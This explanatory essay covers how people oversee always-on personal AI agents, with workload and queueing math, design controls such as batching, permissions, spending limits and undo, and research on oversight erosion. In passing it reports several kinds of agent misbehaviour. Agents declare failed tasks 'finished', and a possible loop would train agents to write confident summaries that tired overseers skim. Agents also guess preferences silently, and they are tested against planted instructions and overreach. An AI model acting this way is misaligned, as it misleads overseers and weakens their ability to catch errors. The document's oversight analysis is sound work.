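A user who is away can catch a mistake in a visible browser only by opening it at the right moment. The browser is more useful after the agent has asked for help. For example, a user who gets a request to pay for museum tickets could open the dot's computer and check the date on the checkout page.

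### How many agents fit into one person's time

Suppose each agent needs $a$ seconds of attention every $T$ seconds, and the user takes $s$ seconds to switch to its task. The share of the user's time that $N$ agents take up is

$$U = \frac{N(a+s)}{T}$$

If each agent needs 30 seconds of attention every 10 minutes and switching between agents takes no time, one person can oversee at most 20 agents, with no time left for anything else. The limit falls to 13 agents if each switch takes 15 seconds, 10 if it takes 30 seconds, and 6 if it takes a minute.

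Even these limits are too generous, because requests don't arrive at convenient intervals. If they arrive at random and switching is free, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time a request waits before the user gets to it:

$$W = \frac{U\,a}{2(1-U)}$$

With 10 agents, the average wait is 15 seconds. It rises to a minute with 16 agents and almost five minutes with 19. The formula somewhat overstates waits for a small group of agents, because an agent that is waiting for an answer may stop working and so stop asking new questions.

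Most users of personal agents have other things to do. In this example, each agent needs three minutes of oversight an hour. Someone who can spare six minutes an hour can therefore oversee two agents, but would still face 12 interruptions an hour.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, focuses on organisations whose agents interact with one another. One of the failures it examines is oversight that becomes saturated faster than people can intervene. When agents interact, one agent's mistake can lead several others to need help at once, which would make the waits longer than the formula predicts.

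### Ways to need less attention

A user can oversee more agents if each one asks questions less often, if its questions can wait, or if its mistakes are easy to reverse. Products and prototypes use several methods to achieve this.

Status lists let the user decide when to look. OpenAI's Dots personal agents have an activity view that shows what an agent is doing, what it is watching and what it has finished, and users can stop tasks there, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. A list is quick to read, but a task marked "finished" may have failed. In the BreakingWeb tests on malfunctioning sites, more than half of the runs that agents declared finished had failed.

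A user who answers agents' questions in batches spends less time switching between agents. Suppose five agents each ask six questions an hour, each answer takes 30 seconds, and each switch takes a minute. Answering the questions one at a time, with a switch for each, takes 45 minutes of every hour. Answering them once an hour, one agent after another, takes 20 minutes, because the user switches only five times. But each question then waits half an hour on average, so batching works best when the agents have other work to do in the meantime.

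Some questions need an immediate answer, so the agent also has to judge urgency. The earlier rule for questions applies to alerts too. If an unnecessary alert takes a minute of the user's time and a missed one wastes 20 minutes, the agent should send an alert whenever the chance that it matters is above 5%. At that threshold, up to 19 in 20 alerts could be unnecessary, so a higher threshold may work better, even though the agent would miss some urgent cases.

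Background agents often wait for something to happen, such as returned tickets to a sold-out exhibition going on sale. Magentic-UI, a prototype by Mozannar and colleagues, has "Sentinel Steps" for long-running monitoring tasks like this. (They are unrelated to Sentinel, the agent that checks Muse's actions.) These steps save the user from watching, but their value depends on how often they check. Suppose returned tickets stay on sale for 20 minutes. An agent that checks every three hours has an 11% chance of seeing them. If the user takes 10 minutes to approve the purchase, the chance of getting the tickets falls to about 6%. An agent that checks every five minutes would always see them early enough for the user to approve the purchase.

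Frequent checks cost more, though. NDTV Profit reports that Duet's regular background checks use up a subscriber's allowance faster than ordinary chats do.

With a standing permission, an agent wouldn't have to wait for the user's reply. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents* (2026) reports that users can let a dot take some actions on its own and block others. Muse users can choose whether it can only read their email or also send messages. But OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says the user must approve every purchase, and Duet has the same rule. Neither a dot nor Duet could buy the returned tickets while its user was asleep, even if the user would have allowed it in advance.

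Standing permissions can also cover more than the user remembers granting. Help Net Security reports that apps a user has connected to Claude carry over to Duet. Dots share their app permissions with ChatGPT. Someone who connected their email so that a chatbot could answer questions about it may not have had an always-on agent in mind. Disconnecting an app stops new access in both products, but doesn't erase what the agent has already remembered. Similarly, with the scheduled tasks that Anthropic added to Claude in Chrome in November 2025, a user who schedules a weekly errand authorises 52 runs a year with a single instruction.

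A spending limit caps the loss if it covers all the agents together. Ten agents that can each spend $60 can spend $600 in total, and a limit on each purchase doesn't stop one agent from buying the same tickets twice. A weekly budget for the whole group would cap the loss in both cases.

Being able to undo an agent's actions is the most useful protection when nobody is watching, because it still works after the mistake. Meta says that purchases Muse makes through Link, a payment service, come with free returns and a return guarantee on eligible items. That would help if the agent bought the wrong shoes and the user noticed in time, but probably not if it bought non-refundable tickets. Stopping a task also doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending messages.

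### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's programming interface to examine how people oversee agents in real use. Its findings on how oversight changes with experience come from people using Claude Code, mostly for programming, so they may not apply to people who use an agent for shopping or email.

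New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code approve all its own actions about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, Blockchain News reports. A turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user.

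CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, which reproduces the main findings, describes this as a change in method, in which people stop reviewing each action and step in only when needed. This reading is plausible, and it suggests that users who turn on automatic approval may still be paying attention.

The data have other explanations, however. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that Claude Code requires manual approval by default, so part of the change may reflect users adjusting the settings as they get to know the product. People who disliked the agent may also have left long before their 750th session. Interruptions could rise even if users were no more attentive, because someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one, while someone who has turned approvals off has to interrupt. The rates also don't show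 whether people interrupted at the right moments or how many mistakes they missed.

It is unclear whether users of background agents could work in the same way. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki, so a programmer can easily stay and watch. The longest turns, which were rare, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. A Muse user who closes the app and goes to work can stop approving each action, as a programmer can, but is much less able to interrupt the agent.

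### Can oversight last?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice and awareness its operator has when something goes wrong. A user who no longer does the work loses skill at it, loses track of what the agent is doing, and starts to rely on shortcuts such as trusting a fluent explanation.

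Mitchell and colleagues add that this could become a feedback loop. If a developer trains agents using approvals as a sign of success, tired users who approve everything will reward agents for confident, easily skimmed summaries. Those summaries would make careful review even less likely.

They propose several remedies:

- A company can plant known errors in an agent's work to test whether the overseer notices them, and respond to misses with a break, a change of task or retraining.
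- Employers can limit workloads by enforcing breaks and sharing long tasks between several people.
- Auditors can re-examine past decisions, and compare the agent's summaries with the raw log of its actions.
- Overseers can regularly do the underlying task without AI, to keep up their skills.

The evidence for this position comes from earlier research, including work on automation, studies of people writing essays with chatbots, and reports from programmers who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues ran no new experiment, and they present the feedback loop as a possibility. For simple errands, their case that people lose attention is stronger than their case that people lose skill. Someone who buys museum tickets through an agent for a year will still be able to read a date, but a business owner who stops doing the accounts may well become worse at spotting mistakes in them.

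They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The experienced Claude Code users may have partly adapted.

The remedies suit employers better than households. A person with one agent has no colleague to take the next shift, and it takes many planted errors to measure how often someone catches them. If a user catches 12 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. With one approval request a day, and one planted error in every ten requests, that test would take 200 days. Audits are easier to do at home. If an agent completes 20 tasks a day and gets one wrong, a user who checks four at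 random each day will miss most of the errors but has an 89% chance of finding at least one within ten days.

Mozannar and colleagues expect even reliable agents to need their users, because ambiguity and personal preferences will remain. Their experiments support the value of human help, but Magentic-UI wasn't reliable enough to test this claim, since it got most of the test questions wrong without help. The study that led to Morae offers some support for the claim, because the agent in that study often guessed at users' preferences without them knowing they had a choice.

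This kind of involvement fits background agents fairly well, because a question about taste can often wait until evening. It also doesn't require the user to stay alert for errors, an ability that Mitchell and colleagues expect to decline.

The companies that sell background agents expect software to handle most actions and the user to approve the few that matter. OpenAI says its dots have become less likely to ask for permission a user has already given, while still checking before important actions. Anthropic says it will keep adjusting how often Duet asks. Sheasha (2026) of Meta acknowledges in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that letting an agent run unattended "didn't always work out as planned" when staff tried it. He writes that Muse will still make mistakes, but expects its safeguards to make them rarer and less harmful.

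The evidence from Anthropic and Meta is mainly about the software. Anthropic tested Duet on routine tasks, on planted instructions, and in situations that encouraged it to exceed its authority. It also hired outside security testers. Meta drew on months of internal use and pays up to $300,000 for reports of security flaws. These efforts can show that an agent stops before a payment, but not that the user will notice when the payment is wrong. In the experiments on finished web tasks, people who knew their job was to find errors still missed many of them.

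If an agent asks for approval less often, people could review each request more carefully, or they could know too little to judge it. Both effects could appear in tasks such as payroll, which Duet can prepare and run through a connected service. After approving eleven correct monthly payrolls, a business owner may approve the twelfth without noticing that an employee's bank details have changed. The owner would be more likely to notice if the request highlighted what was different from last month instead of listing every payment again.
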